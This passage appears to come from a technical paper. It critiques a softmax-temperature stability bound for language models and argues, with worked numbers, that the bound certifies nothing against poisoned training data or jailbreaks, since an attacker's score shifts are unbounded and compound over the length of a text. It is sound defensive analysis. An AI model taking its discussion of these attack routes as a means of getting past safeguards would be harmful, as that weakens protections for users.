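The bound of 2d/T takes the change in the scores as given, and the proof doesn't limit how far an attacker can move the scores by changing the training data or the prompt. It therefore doesn't establish that this stability protects against poisoned training data or jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules), as Zhao and colleagues suggest it could. PixelDP can turn its inequality into a certificate because it controls the sensitivity of the layers before the noise. For a language model, the corresponding quantity is the sensitivity of the whole network to its prompt. If a new prompt moves some scores by 5 at T = 1, the bound allows a word to become e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely.

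The bound also grows with the length of the text, because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If every score moves by at most 0.1 at T = 1, one word's probability changes by a factor of at most 1.22, but the probability of a 200-word text can change by a factor of e^40, which is more than 10^17. To keep that factor below e, no score could move by more than 0.0025 at any step. Raising the temperature would lower the bound but greatly reduce the quality of the text. On the web texts, going from 0.8 to 1.0 lowered the bound by a fifth and almost tripled the perplexity of softmax sampling.
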